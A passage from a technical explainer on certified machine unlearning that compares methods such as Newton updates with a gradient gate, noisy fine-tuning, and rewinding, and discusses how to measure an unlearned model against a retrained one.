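Retraining only when the total exceeds the budget causes a further problem. Suppose that, at some request, one draw of b in ten pushes the total over the budget, and the operator replaces the models from those draws with newly trained ones. Models like the ones replaced then appear about a tenth as often as they would if the operator always retrained. This roughly tenfold difference exceeds the factor of 2.72 that ε = 1 allows, apart from the small allowance δ.

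Chien and colleagues repeat the independence requirement in their version of the theorem, then use data-dependent bounds without discussing the conflict. The closest thing to an answer comes from work on differential privacy that uses the same random term in the loss. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) points out that earlier privacy proofs wrongly treated a gradient at the trained weights as independent of the noise. One of its proofs splits that gradient into its value at the weights training would reach without noise, which cannot depend on b, and the change that b causes. The bound on that change is proportional to the maximum curvature of one example's loss divided by the total strength of the penalty. In the logistic regression with λ = 0.1, this ratio is about 0.25/1,000, so the effect would be small, but it grows as the penalty weakens, as the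 table suggests. The result applies to differential privacy and doesn't repair the proof for removal.

Falling back on the worst-case bound helps only partly, because its derivation ignores b when limiting the size of the trained weights. With σ = 10, 10,000 examples and 784 weights, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, b typically has a length of about 280. Including b raises the limit on ‖Δ‖ from 2 to about 2.03 and the bound by about 3%. An operator could allow for this by using a length in the bound that b almost never exceeds and adding the probability that b exceeds it to δ.

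Publication noise avoids the problem if training is deterministic and each update starts from the weights before the operator added noise. The operator then draws the noise after computing the update, so neither the residual nor the decision to retrain can depend on it.

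## Measuring the residual after every deletion

At each deletion, the algorithm of Guo and colleagues adds a bound to its running total but never computes the residual. The total is usually far too high, but it can be too low if the model contains an error that the bounds don't cover. In the one-parameter example, suppose the operator has deleted 10, stopped at 2.1 instead of 2, and now has to delete 3. The remaining data are 1 and 2, with mean 1.5. The update of Guo and colleagues removes only the deleted point's contribution and moves w from 2.1 to 2.1 − 0.9/2 = 1.65. The bound for this step is zero because the loss is quadratic, so the running total stays the same. But the residual, which is the gradient 2w − 3 on the retained data, is still 0.3 at w = 1.65. Because the curvature has fallen from 3 to 2, the distance from the retrained model has grown from 0.1 to 0.15.

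An operator who computes the gradient on the retained data after each deletion finds the residual gradient of 0.3, regardless of its cause. A Newton step then removes it: 1.65 − 0.3/2 = 1.5. The measurement takes one pass over the retained data. Methods that rely on this measurement use publication noise, because noise in the training loss would affect the measured residual.

### Gradient descent from the previous model

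Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, proved that the error need not grow with the number of deletions. After each request, the operator runs a fixed number of gradient descent steps on the retained data, starting from the previous model. Let κ be the ratio of the largest curvature of the loss to the smallest. With a suitable step size, each step multiplies the distance from the retrained model by at most

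r = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

Let s be the furthest that one deletion can move the minimum. A model within a distance E of the old minimum is within E + s of the new one, and I steps reduce this to at most r^I(E + s). If E was at most

s · r^I / (1 − r^I),

then so is the new distance. By induction, the same limit holds after every deletion round.

In the earlier logistic regression with 10,000 examples and λ = 0.1, one deletion moves the minimum by at most 0.002. The curvature lies between 1,000 and 3,500, so κ is 3.5 and r is about 0.56. With ten steps per deletion, the model stays within about 0.0000056 of the retrained one as long as the dataset stays roughly the same size. The worst-case bound for Guo and colleagues' Newton update is 0.00001 after one deletion and about 0.0023 after 225.

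Neel and colleagues don't measure the residual either. They set the number of steps in advance from limits on the slope and curvature of the loss, so an operator who gets those limits wrong receives no warning.

### Hidden and published models

After the last step, the operator adds Gaussian noise to the weights and publishes the result. The next deletion round can start from the noise-free weights, which the operator keeps as a hidden state, or from the published model, in which case the operator discards the noise-free weights. Neel and colleagues call the second option perfect unlearning, and later work calls the first partial unlearning.

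A hidden state gives each round a better starting point, but the guarantee doesn't cover the hidden state itself. In the basis-vector regression, someone who steals the hidden weights can see that the third weight is 0.001, as if the operator had never added noise. Neel and colleagues note that keeping a hidden state requires more trust in the security of the training system.

Starting from the published model avoids that risk, but each round then has to undo the noise from the last one. For a logistic regression with the same curvature, 784 weights, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the theorem of Neel and colleagues requires about 17 steps for the first deletion and about 18 for the millionth. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues add a penalty and can give useful guarantees only with a hidden state.

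### One release or the whole series

Neel and colleagues give a pointwise guarantee, which compares each published model separately with a retrained model that has received the same amount of noise. A pathwise guarantee compares the whole series of published models with a series of retrained models, each with its own noise. The (ε, δ) inequalities then apply to anything an observer could compute from all the releases together.

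A pointwise guarantee can be weak protection against someone who collects releases. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) constructs an algorithm that satisfies a pointwise guarantee for any ε above zero, yet its hidden state reveals the deleted record to anyone who sees enough later releases.

A pathwise guarantee needs more noise because an observer can average the errors across releases. Suppose every release is offset from the retrained model by a distance τ in the same direction, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging the errors of T releases leaves the offset at τ but reduces the noise to σ/√T. To hide the offset as well as in a single release, the operator has to increase σ by a factor of √T.

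*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, a paper by Chen Shang and three colleagues at Columbia University, turns this into a condition. If every model is within τ of the retrained one before the noise, the series satisfies the inequalities whenever

v/2 + √(2v · ln(1/δ)) ≤ ε, where v = Tτ²/σ².

For a single release at ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the paper sets σ to about 10.8 times τ. If the operator uses the same noise for 300 releases, v is about 2.6, and the condition holds only for ε of at least 9.7, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 16,000. Multiplying the noise by √300 ≈ 17.3 brings ε for the whole series back to 1. The operator has to choose T before the first release, because the noise in that release depends on it.

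### The gradient gate

Shang and colleagues replace the fixed number of steps with a measurement. Before the first deletion, the operator chooses a tolerance τ, the noise scale σ and a maximum number of Newton updates J. Each deletion round then goes as follows:

1. Remove the deleted point from the retained data, and start from the hidden state or from the last published model.
2. Compute the gradient on the retained data and make one Newton update.
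3. Measure the residual norm at the new weights. If it is at most μτ, accept them. This test is the gradient gate.
4. If the gate fails, go back to step 2, for up to J updates in all.
5. If the gate still fails after J updates, run a slower recovery procedure until it passes.
6. Add fresh noise and publish the model. Keep the accepted weights as the hidden state, or discard them and keep only the published model.

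By the residual inequality, any model that passes the gate is within τ of the retrained one.

Shang and colleagues compute the Newton step d with the conjugate gradient method, which solves Hd = g for the current gradient g without forming or inverting the Hessian H. The method starts from d = 0 and improves d one direction at a time, choosing the directions so that later steps don't undo the progress of earlier ones. Each iteration multiplies H by a single vector, which takes about as much work as computing a gradient. The iterations stop once ‖g − Hd‖ is at most μτ/8, which puts the new weights within τ/8 of those from an exact Newton update.

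The recovery procedure is gradient descent. It tries a step of 1 times the gradient and halves the step until the loss falls sufficiently. It starts from the weights that failed the gate, or from all-zero weights if those have a lower loss. Shang and colleagues prove that, assuming exact arithmetic, it produces weights that pass the gate after finitely many steps.

Recovery makes the privacy guarantee independent of how well the Newton updates work. Every published model has passed the gate, so before noise is added it is within τ of the retrained model, regardless of the earlier releases. The noise is calibrated to τ, which the operator fixed in advance, not to the measured residual. The guarantee therefore depends only on the conditions on the loss and the penalty. It holds even for datasets on which the Newton updates fail, though these take more computing time.

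### One, two or three updates

The main theorems give the number of Newton updates that is enough to pass the gate without recovery. They cover large models, in which the number of weights p is a fixed fraction of the number of examples n. They also allow up to a fixed fraction of the data to be deleted, one point at a time. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column gives the largest increase in expected loss on new data, relative to the retrained model, over the whole series.

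| Next round starts from | Guarantee | Tolerance τ | Noise per weight | Updates | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden model | Pointwise | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1 | 1/n |
| Hidden model | Pathwise | 1/n | √T/n | 2 | √T/n^1.5 |
| Published model | Pointwise | 1/n | 1/n | 2 | 1/n^1.5 |
| Published model | Pathwise | 1/n | √T/n | 3 | √T/n^1.5 |

One deletion can move the minimum by a distance that doesn't shrink as n grows. But the move is spread over many weights, each of which changes only slightly, so the curvature hardly changes along the way. A single Newton update therefore leaves an error of only about 1/√n. A second update roughly squares the error, to about 1/n.

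With a hidden state and a pointwise guarantee, noise of 1/√n per weight hides the error from one update and does little damage to the predictions. A pathwise guarantee requires √T times as much noise. If T is a fixed fraction of n, the noise per weight would not shrink as n grows. Shang and colleagues therefore tighten the tolerance to about 1/n, which takes a second update.

When each round starts from the published model, the noise in that model also affects the next update. For the pointwise guarantee, the tighter tolerance keeps the noise small enough that two updates suffice. For the pathwise guarantee, the noise is about 1/√n per weight, and its total length over p weights doesn't shrink with n. Two updates reduce the error to order 1/n, which may still be several times the tolerance, and a third brings it below the tolerance.

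Zou and colleagues needed two updates for a single deletion in models of this size, while this table shows one. They used Laplace noise, whose typical length grows in proportion to the number of weights. The length of Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of that number, so it can hide the larger error left by a single update without ruining the predictions.

These counts require stronger assumptions than the privacy guarantee does. The inputs must be normally distributed, with no direction varying vastly more than another, and extreme responses must be very unlikely. The loss must be convex and smooth. The penalty must be strongly convex and act on each weight separately, and its strength must stay fixed as the dataset grows. The first deletion must start from a model trained to the exact minimum on the full data. Even then, the counts hold only for sufficiently large n and with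 high probability, so they may fail on some datasets.

The order of deletions is also fixed without regard to the data or the published models. This condition matters for the privacy guarantee too. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that guarantees for fixed sequences can fail when people decide what to delete after seeing a published model.

A further theorem shows that the counts can't be lowered in general. For each setting with two or three updates, Shang and colleagues construct a family of models that meets all the assumptions, and show that with probability approaching 1, at least one deletion needs the full number. In their example for the pathwise guarantee with published models, every response is zero, so the minimum stays at zero after every deletion, and the noise from the first release alone makes three updates necessary in the second round. The theorem applies to worst-case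 models at the tolerances and noise levels in the table. Fewer updates may be enough in other models or with a looser tolerance.

### Three hundred deletions in a row

Shang and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with logistic regression and a ridge penalty. Each round started from the published model, which is the harder case. The main runs had 1,200 examples, 300 weights and 300 deletions, with λ = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. The tolerance was 1/1,200. The penalty guarantees a curvature of at least 0.1, so the gate accepted a residual norm of at most 0.1/1,200, or about 0.00008.

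The first experiment compared how much computation the methods needed on data that varied a thousand times more in one direction than in the others. In ten runs with the pathwise guarantee, 14 of the 3,000 deletions failed the gate after the third update and needed recovery. The theorem doesn't exclude such failures, since it holds only for large enough n and the uneven data fit its assumptions poorly. Including the recoveries, the Newton method took fewer arithmetic operations than gradient descent with the same gate, which needed about 125 times as many with an adaptive step size and 132 times as many with a fixed one.

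The Newton method has an advantage on lopsided data because the number of gradient descent steps grows in proportion to the curvature ratio κ, while the number of conjugate gradient iterations grows only with the square root of κ. Shang and colleagues compared the methods' computation only on lopsided data, so the advantage is probably smaller on evenly spread data.

A second experiment used evenly spread datasets of 600 to 4,800 examples to measure how much predictive quality the published models lost. Each doubling of the dataset cut the largest increase in expected loss by about 63% with the pointwise guarantee and 48% with the pathwise one. The theory predicts 65% and 50%. Retrained models with the same noise lost almost as much predictive quality, so most of the decline came from the publication noise and very little from the unlearning.

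The third experiment followed the error itself, again on evenly spread data and with 20 runs for each guarantee. At every round, Shang and colleagues trained a reference model on the retained data, until its own residual norm was below 10⁻¹⁰, and measured the distance to it. At round 300 of the pathwise runs, the mean distances were:

| Point in the round | Distance in tolerances | Distance |
|---|---|---|
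| On entry, before any update | 3,347 | 2.8 |
| After the first Newton update | 139 | 0.12 |
| At acceptance, before new noise | 0.028 | 0.00002 |

An entry error of more than 3,000 tolerances may look as if 299 deletions had left a large accumulated error, but most of it is the publication noise from the previous round. The paper sets the noise for a pathwise guarantee to

σ = 2τ√(2T · ln(1/δ))/ε,

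which here is about 0.152 per weight. Over 300 weights, the noise has a typical length of 0.152 × √300 ≈ 2.6, or about 3,150 tolerances.

The rest of the entry error comes almost entirely from the latest deletion. The previous round's model had passed the gate, so before the noise was added it was at most one tolerance from its own retrained model. Random noise in 300 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction, so the squared lengths of the noise and the rest of the error add up to the squared entry error. The noise accounts for about 89% of that total. The remainder corresponds to a distance of about 0.9, or 1,100 tolerances, which is roughly how far deleting one example moved the minimum. With the pointwise guarantee, the noise has a length of only about 0.16, so the deletion probably causes most of the entry error.

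### Which measurements are informative

The final error of 0.028 tolerances is less impressive than it looks. The algorithm releases a model only after it passes the gate, so the final error would have been at most one tolerance even if the Newton updates had performed badly and all 300 deletions had needed recovery. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the gate partly enforces the small values and that the runs don't show that each round shrinks the error on its own.

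The value can be well below 1 for two reasons. The last Newton update often brings the residual far below the threshold, since each update roughly squares the error. The gate is also based on the lowest possible curvature, 0.1, but the data add curvature, so the true distance is usually smaller than the residual norm divided by 0.1.

The measurements from before acceptance are more informative, because the gate doesn't constrain them. The fall from 3,347 to 139 tolerances shows what one Newton update achieves from a noisy start. The number of updates per round and the number of gate failures show whether the method still works as the dataset shrinks, and an operator can record both without extra computation. Measuring the entry error as a distance requires a retrained model, but the residual norm on entry is a substitute that takes little compute. If this norm rises over many rounds while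 the noise stays the same, the deletions may be getting harder or the software may have a fault.

The residual can be small even when the data used to compute it is wrong. Suppose a bug leaves the 10 in the retained data of the one-parameter example. The gradient at w = 4 is then zero, so the model passes the gate and the operator publishes it with nothing removed. Retraining separately on the correct data gives w = 2, which exposes the error. Shang and colleagues kept their reference models out of the algorithm, so the distances they report are independent of the gate in this sense.

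The records can also leak information. The privacy guarantee covers only the published models, and Shang and colleagues state that iteration counts, recovery flags and timings would need a separate analysis. An unusual example may take more updates to remove than a typical one, so someone who reads a public log of update counts could infer something about the kind of example the operator deleted.

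## Why a small gradient proves less in neural networks

The gradient gate in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* relies on strong convexity to bound the distance from the retrained model. A neural network's loss usually has many minima separated by regions of negative curvature, so no positive strong-convexity constant μ exists. The residual still shows whether training on the retained data has converged, but not whether retraining would have converged to the same point.

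### Two minima

Suppose a model has one weight, w. The loss on the retained data is (w² − 1)², which has minima at w = 1 and w = −1 and a local maximum between them at w = 0. The deleted point adds a loss of −0.5w, which pushes w in the positive direction. Training uses gradient descent with small steps, starting at w = −0.05.

Training on the full data starts with a gradient of about −0.30, so w moves right, crosses zero and settles near 1.057. Retraining on the retained data alone starts with a gradient of about 0.20, so w moves left and ends at −1.

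When the deletion request arrives, the model is at w = 1.057 and the residual is 0.5. One Newton update takes w to 1.0044 and the residual to 0.035. A second takes w to 1.00003 and the residual to 0.0002. The updates are converging to w = 1, where the residual is exactly zero, but the retrained model is 2 away. The deleted point determined which minimum training reached, and no measurement near w = 1 can detect this. The local curvature is 8 at both minima, so it doesn't distinguish them either. An operator who used 8 as μ would conclude after the first update that the retrained model was within 0.0044 of the current one.

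If the starting point is random, the test is whether unlearned models have the same distribution as retrained ones. Suppose the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Retraining then ends at w = 1 half the time. Training on the full data ends on the right whenever it starts above −0.127, which happens 56% of the time, and the unlearning update leaves each model on the same side of the hill. The deleted point has therefore raised the chance of ending on the right from 50% to 56%, even though every one of these models has a residual of zero. In a real network, the order of the training batches can also decide which minimum training reaches.

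### Examples with almost no gradient

*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) computes the fully trained model's residual before any update from the deleted points' gradients alone, which takes much less time than a pass over the retained data. In a strongly convex model, a deleted point with a tiny gradient has hardly moved the minimum, so a model that passes the gate without an update retains little of that point's influence. This does not hold for a network large enough to fit every training example closely.

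When a network memorises the picture of a cat labelled "chair", the gradient for that picture becomes small. With the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the network's output scores is the predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for "chair" and 0 for every other label. Early in training, the network may give "chair" a probability of 0.001, so the entry for that label is −0.999. Once the network has memorised the picture and gives "chair" a probability of 0.999, the entry is −0.001. The gradient with respect to the weights also shrinks about a thousandfold, unless the scores have become much more sensitive to the weights. A model retrained without the picture would call it a cat, so the example's influence is greatest when its gradient is close to zero. If the threshold were slightly above that gradient, the operator could publish the original model unchanged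 and still pass the check.

Good performance on the retained data is weak evidence for a similar reason. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted one of ten clothing classes from a small image classifier's training data and continued training on the other nine with gradient descent. Accuracy on the retained data rose slightly, from 89.9% to 90.1%, but the model still recognised 84.7% of the deleted class, compared with 0% for a retrained model. Bui and colleagues call matching the retrained model's loss on the retained data a necessary condition for unlearning, and this result suggests that it is far from sufficient.

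### Newton updates on flat and negative curvature

Newton updates can also become very large in neural networks. A Newton update divides the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the matching eigenvalue, so a gradient component of 0.01 with an eigenvalue of 0.00001 produces a step of 1,000. In the clothing classifier, which has 20,728 weights, many eigenvalues were zero or nearly zero after training, and their number grew as training went on. A fine-tuned Llama-2 language model had negative eigenvalues as well.

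There are two common remedies. The pseudo-inverse skips the directions in which the eigenvalue is exactly zero, but still divides by the tiny ones. Damping adds a constant α to every eigenvalue. With α = 0.001, it still multiplies the gradient by 1,000 in flat directions. Bui and colleagues compared both with their own method when deleting a class:

| Method | Length of update | Accuracy on retained data | Accuracy on deleted class |
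|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | – | 91.2% | 0% |
| Pseudo-inverse | 3,709 | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| Damping, α = 0.001 | 839 | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| Cubic regularisation | 0.36 | 88.7% | 1.4% |

Anyone who looked only at the deleted class would rate the damped update highly, although it reduced the classifier to guessing.

Where the curvature is negative, a Newton update can increase the loss. In the two-minima example, the first update moves w from 0.3 to −0.074, and the second moves it to 0.0008. The updates are converging on the local maximum between the minima, where the residual is also zero, so the gate would accept the model with the highest loss in that region.

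Bui and colleagues use cubic regularisation, which adds a penalty on the cube of the step length to the quadratic approximation behind the Newton update. The penalty acts as damping that grows with the length of the step, so the operator doesn't have to choose α by hand. They prove that the method reaches a point with a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature, which rules out the hilltop at w = 0 but allows both w = 1 and w = −1. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, left an (ε, δ) guarantee to future research. The convergence proof in the later version concerns only the loss on the retained data.

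The full method took 6,355 seconds on the small classifier, about a hundred times as long as retraining. A variant that uses small random batches took 36 seconds. On a fine-tuned Llama-2, the variant took 85 seconds, while retraining took 4,792. When the variant was used to remove one class of images from a larger network over five rounds, the network's accuracy on that class fell from 96.4% to 2.3%.

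### A distance limit from bounded weights

Zhang and colleagues do prove a limit on the distance from the retrained network. They assume that the curvature changes by at most M per unit of distance, and they keep the length of the weight vector below a fixed R during training. The operator makes one Newton update with a damping term α larger than any eigenvalue of the Hessian. If training reaches the best model within the length limit, the updated network is at most

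2R(MR + α) / (α + h)

from the retrained one, where h is the smallest eigenvalue.

This guarantee adds nothing when h is zero or negative, because the formula then never falls below 2R, and any two models whose weight vectors are no longer than R are already at most 2R apart. For such a network, the operator could prove at least as strong a bound for the original model without updating it.

Their measurements on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, are consistent with this interpretation. The bounds in the table also account for incomplete training and an approximate inverse of the Hessian.

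| Damping α | Proven limit on the distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

With α = 10,000, the update is about a ten-thousandth of the gradient, so the weights hardly change. Yet this network was the closest of all to the retrained one, which suggests that the update did not bring the weights any closer.

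The noise added to the weights before publication must be scaled to the proven limit. For a limit of 43.8, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the paper's formula gives a standard deviation of about 98 for every weight, which would make the network useless. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1,000 in one of their tests of how noise affects accuracy, on a smaller network. An ε that large allows probabilities to differ by a factor with 435 digits. They acknowledge that ε can't be very small if the network is to remain useful. They also choose M by hand because finding a true upper limit is impractical, so even the stated ε is imprecise.

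Zhang and colleagues also tested a sequence of deletions. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the 73,257 training images of house numbers in SVHN, then unlearned 10,000 of them in ten rounds. Each round started from the previous model and used the full gradient on the retained data. The gradient norm fell over the rounds, the proven limit fell with it, and accuracy held up. They attribute this to each retained set being part of the one before, so that every update also lowers the loss on the data that later rounds will keep.

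The falling norm shows that ten successive updates did not destabilize the network, which matters because Bui and colleagues found that updates can explode. But ordinary training on the retained data would also tend to lower the norm, and in the two-minima example the norm falls from 0.5 to 0.0002 while the distance from the retrained model stays at about 2. The test recorded the gradient norm, the proven limit and accuracy after each round, but not the distance from a retrained network. The proven limit can't reveal accumulated error either, because it already allows for the largest distance that the length limit permits, however many points the operator has deleted.

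### Guarantees from noise during the update

Another approach is to make the outcome nearly independent of where the update starts. In the two-minima example, suppose the operator limits w to between −1 and 1, adds noise with a standard deviation of 9.7, and then runs gradient descent on the retained data. This noise gives ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for two starting points that are 2 apart. A run from w = 1 now ends at 1 about 54% of the time, and a run from w = −1 ends there about 46% of the time. The guarantee does not depend on the final residual, which is zero in every run.

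So much noise at once ruins a network. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, therefore spread it over many training steps:

1. Shrink the original weights to length R if they are longer.
2. Compute a gradient on a batch of retained data and shrink it to length C if it is longer.
3. Take a step of size η and add normally distributed noise to every weight.
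4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for N steps in all, then train on the retained data as usual, without noise.

The proof compares this run with one that starts from a model trained only on the retained data. The two starting points are at most 2R apart, and each step can push the runs at most 2ηC further apart, because neither gradient is longer than C. The noise has to hide a total shift of 2(R + ηCN), a little at each step. It is enough to set the variance to

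σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (R + ηCN)² / (ε²N).

With R = 20, C = 10, η = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best choice is 200 steps with a noise standard deviation of about 29, compared with 194 for adding all the noise at once. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, lowers the standard deviation further, as does a tighter calculation that Koloskova and colleagues use in practice. The proof does not require convexity, a Hessian or a limit on the curvature, and the original model can be trained by any method.

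The guarantee compares the updated model with the result of applying the same noisy procedure to a retrained model. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), which builds on this method, stresses that "certified" means the model is close to such a reference, not that it passes a particular audit. The guarantee also holds only if the operator actually shortened the gradients and added the noise, which the finished weights do not show.

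Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the training images from a network with about 20,000 weights. Their method needed 10 passes over the data to reach 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while retraining needed 18. Reaching 50% accuracy took 23 and 30 passes. With a feature extractor trained on public images and a harder dataset, the difference was smaller, at 32 passes against 34. They expect the method to have difficulty with large models because the total length of the noise grows with the number of weights.

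It is unclear how much of the original model survives. In one run, accuracy fell to almost zero during 30 noisy steps, but ordinary training from the resulting weights then overtook retraining from scratch within about one pass over the data. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights still held useful information. But weight decay halved the weights at every step, so the direct contribution of the original weights shrank about a billionfold over the 30 steps. The lead may be due more to the noisy weights being a good starting point than to information they retained.

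*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) restarts from an earlier point in training, when the deleted points had had less effect. The operator saves a checkpoint K steps before the end of training and, after a deletion request, reloads it, runs K gradient descent steps on the retained data and adds publication noise. In the two-minima example with a step size of 0.01, the original run crosses zero at step 14. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the crossing leads to −1, as retraining does, while restarting from a later one leads back to 1.

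The proof assumes that retraining starts from the same initial weights, that no example's gradient is longer than C and that the curvature is at most B in size. At each step before the checkpoint, one deleted point among n can push the two runs apart by about 2ηC/n, and the curvature can stretch any existing gap by a factor of 1 + ηB. After the checkpoint only the stretching continues. For N steps in total, the final gap is at most about

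(2C / (Bn)) · ((1 + ηB)^N − (1 + ηB)^K).

With C = B = 1, η = 0.01, n = 10,000 and N = 1,000, the limit is 4.19 with no rewinding and 4.16 after rewinding half the run. Halving the limit requires repeating about 930 of the 1,000 steps, so in this worst case the operator does nearly as much computation as retraining would take. The analysis also applies only when every training step uses the full dataset. In practice, both methods may leak much less than the proven limits. Sarmasarkar and colleagues detected very little leakage from rewinding and from a variant of noisy fine-tuning, but a great deal from a Hessian-based method without a guarantee.

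### A stored correction for every example

*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does most of its computation before any deletion request arrives. During training, the operator keeps a vector for each example that estimates how the final weights would differ if training had left that example out. Computing these vectors requires only Hessian-vector products, as in the conjugate gradient method. To delete an example, the operator adds its stored vector to the weights and then adds noise.

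The estimate follows small changes around the original training run. In the two-minima example, the stored vector settles at −0.053, the same as one Newton update, so this method also ends near 1. Researchers disagree about how far its guarantee extends. Mu and Klabjan list it among the methods for nonconvex losses, while Sarmasarkar and colleagues list it among those that require convexity.

Storage grows with the number of examples times the number of weights. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and 50,000 training images, the vectors would take about 2.2 terabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 45 megabytes for the network itself. Maintaining them also slows training, and Mu and Klabjan report that their own method trained up to 88 times faster. The stored vectors are also the kind of hidden state that Neel and colleagues warned about. The operator can erase the deleted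 example's own vector, but the other examples' vectors come from a training run that included the deleted example.

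## Comparing the updated model with a retrained one

In the two-minima example, the residual was zero even though the updated model was a distance of 2 from the retrained one, and only retraining reveals that gap. An operator who retrains after a deletion no longer needs the updated model, so the comparison is mainly useful in experiments. Researchers retrain for a few forget sets and assume the method works as well on others. They can compare the two models' parameters, predictions, or accuracy on groups of examples, or the distribution of any of these over many training runs.

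### Parameters

The simplest measure is the distance between the two lists of weights. It works well for a strongly convex model because retraining has only one possible result. Shang and colleagues used it this way to track the error over 300 deletions.

A large distance between the weights of the updated and retrained neural networks may not reflect any difference in what they compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, point out that two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. For example, a network with two hidden units that computes 3·max(0, x) + 1·max(0, −2x) has the weights (1, 3, −2, 1), listed unit by unit. Swapping the units gives (−2, 1, 1, 3) and leaves the output the same for every x, but the Euclidean distance between the two lists is 5.1, which is more than the Euclidean norm of either.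 A layer with ten units can be reordered in this way into 3,628,800 arrangements, all with the same output.

Changing the random seed also changes the weights. Zhang and colleagues measured a distance of about 26 between their updated network and a retrained one, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two retrained networks typically are.

A very small distance is more informative because it usually means that the two models behave alike. But as in the basis-vector regression, a weight of 0.001 instead of zero can still reveal the deleted point.

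### Predictions and accuracy

Comparing outputs avoids the problem of reordered units. In *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026), Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues take each example in the forget set, add up the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for every label, and report the largest total. If the unlearned model gives a picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for chair, and the retrained model gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total is 0.4 out of a possible 2.

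The retrained model scores zero on this measure by definition, because it is its own reference. Retraining a second model with a different seed would give a nonzero score that measures how much difference chance alone produces, and it isn't reasonable to expect an unlearned model to do better than that.

Accuracy is easier to measure, and the direction of a mismatch matters:

- If the unlearned model is more accurate on the forget set than the retrained model, some of the deleted examples' influence probably remains. If it is less accurate, the update has gone too far, which can also mark those examples as deleted.
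- Lower accuracy on the retained data or on test data suggests that the update damaged the model.
- Higher test accuracy than the retrained model's looks like a success, but the model may still be benefiting from the deleted data.

Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, combine the three accuracies using an existing score called Tug-of-War (ToW). For each accuracy, they divide the gap from the retrained model by the retrained model's accuracy and subtract the result from 1, then multiply the three results. On CIFAR-10, SalUn, a method that updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set, had gaps of 1.5 percentage points on test images, 1.6 on forgotten images and 1.4 on retained images. Its score was 0.984 × 0.983 × 0.986 ≈ 0.95, close to the perfect score of 1.

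Averages can hide large errors. If an update makes half the forgotten images too easy for the model and the other half too hard, accuracy on the forget set may still exactly match the retrained model's.

### Distributions over many training runs

A single retrained model is only one sample of what retraining can produce. In the two-minima example with a random starting point, an unlearned model at w = 1 is either 0 or 2 away from a retrained one, depending on the seed. Neither distance measures the deleted point's effect, which was to raise the chance of ending at 1 from 50% to 56%. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 1,000 models of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and fewer if the effect were larger.

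Comparing the distributions of all the weights would take far too many models, so researchers usually compare one number per example. Xiao and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that label. Log-odds separate probabilities close to 1, rising from 2.2 at p = 0.9 to 6.9 at p = 0.999.

For each example, Xiao and colleagues estimate two distributions of this number, one over many unlearned models and one over many retrained models. Their measure, distribution non-overlap (DNO), is 1 minus the area shared by the two density curves. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Two normal curves of equal width whose means are one standard deviation apart have a DNO of 0.38.

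On CIFAR-10, this measure ranks the methods quite differently from ToW:

| Method | ToW (higher is better) | DNO (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuning on the retained data | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| SEMU | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| SalUn | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| SALA | 0.97 | 0.14 |

SEMU, like SalUn, restricts the update to a small part of the network. Both beat plain fine-tuning on average accuracy but do much worse than it on individual examples. A DNO of 0.90 corresponds to two normal curves 3.3 standard deviations apart. DNO averages the results for forgotten and retained examples, so a high value can come from changes to the retained examples as well as from incomplete removal.

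SALA, Xiao and colleagues' own method, adds a term to the unlearning loss that pulls each example's log-odds towards an estimate of their distribution after retraining. Since DNO measures the same log-odds, SALA's low score is partly a result of this term, and is weak evidence about the model's other outputs.

The number of runs also limits the precision. The CIFAR-10 results come from 64 unlearning tasks, each with a random 20% of the training images as the forget set, so a given image is forgotten in only about 13 of them. For the larger ImageNet dataset, there were 16 tasks with a third of the images forgotten, so each image has only about five values, which give a rough idea of a distribution at best.

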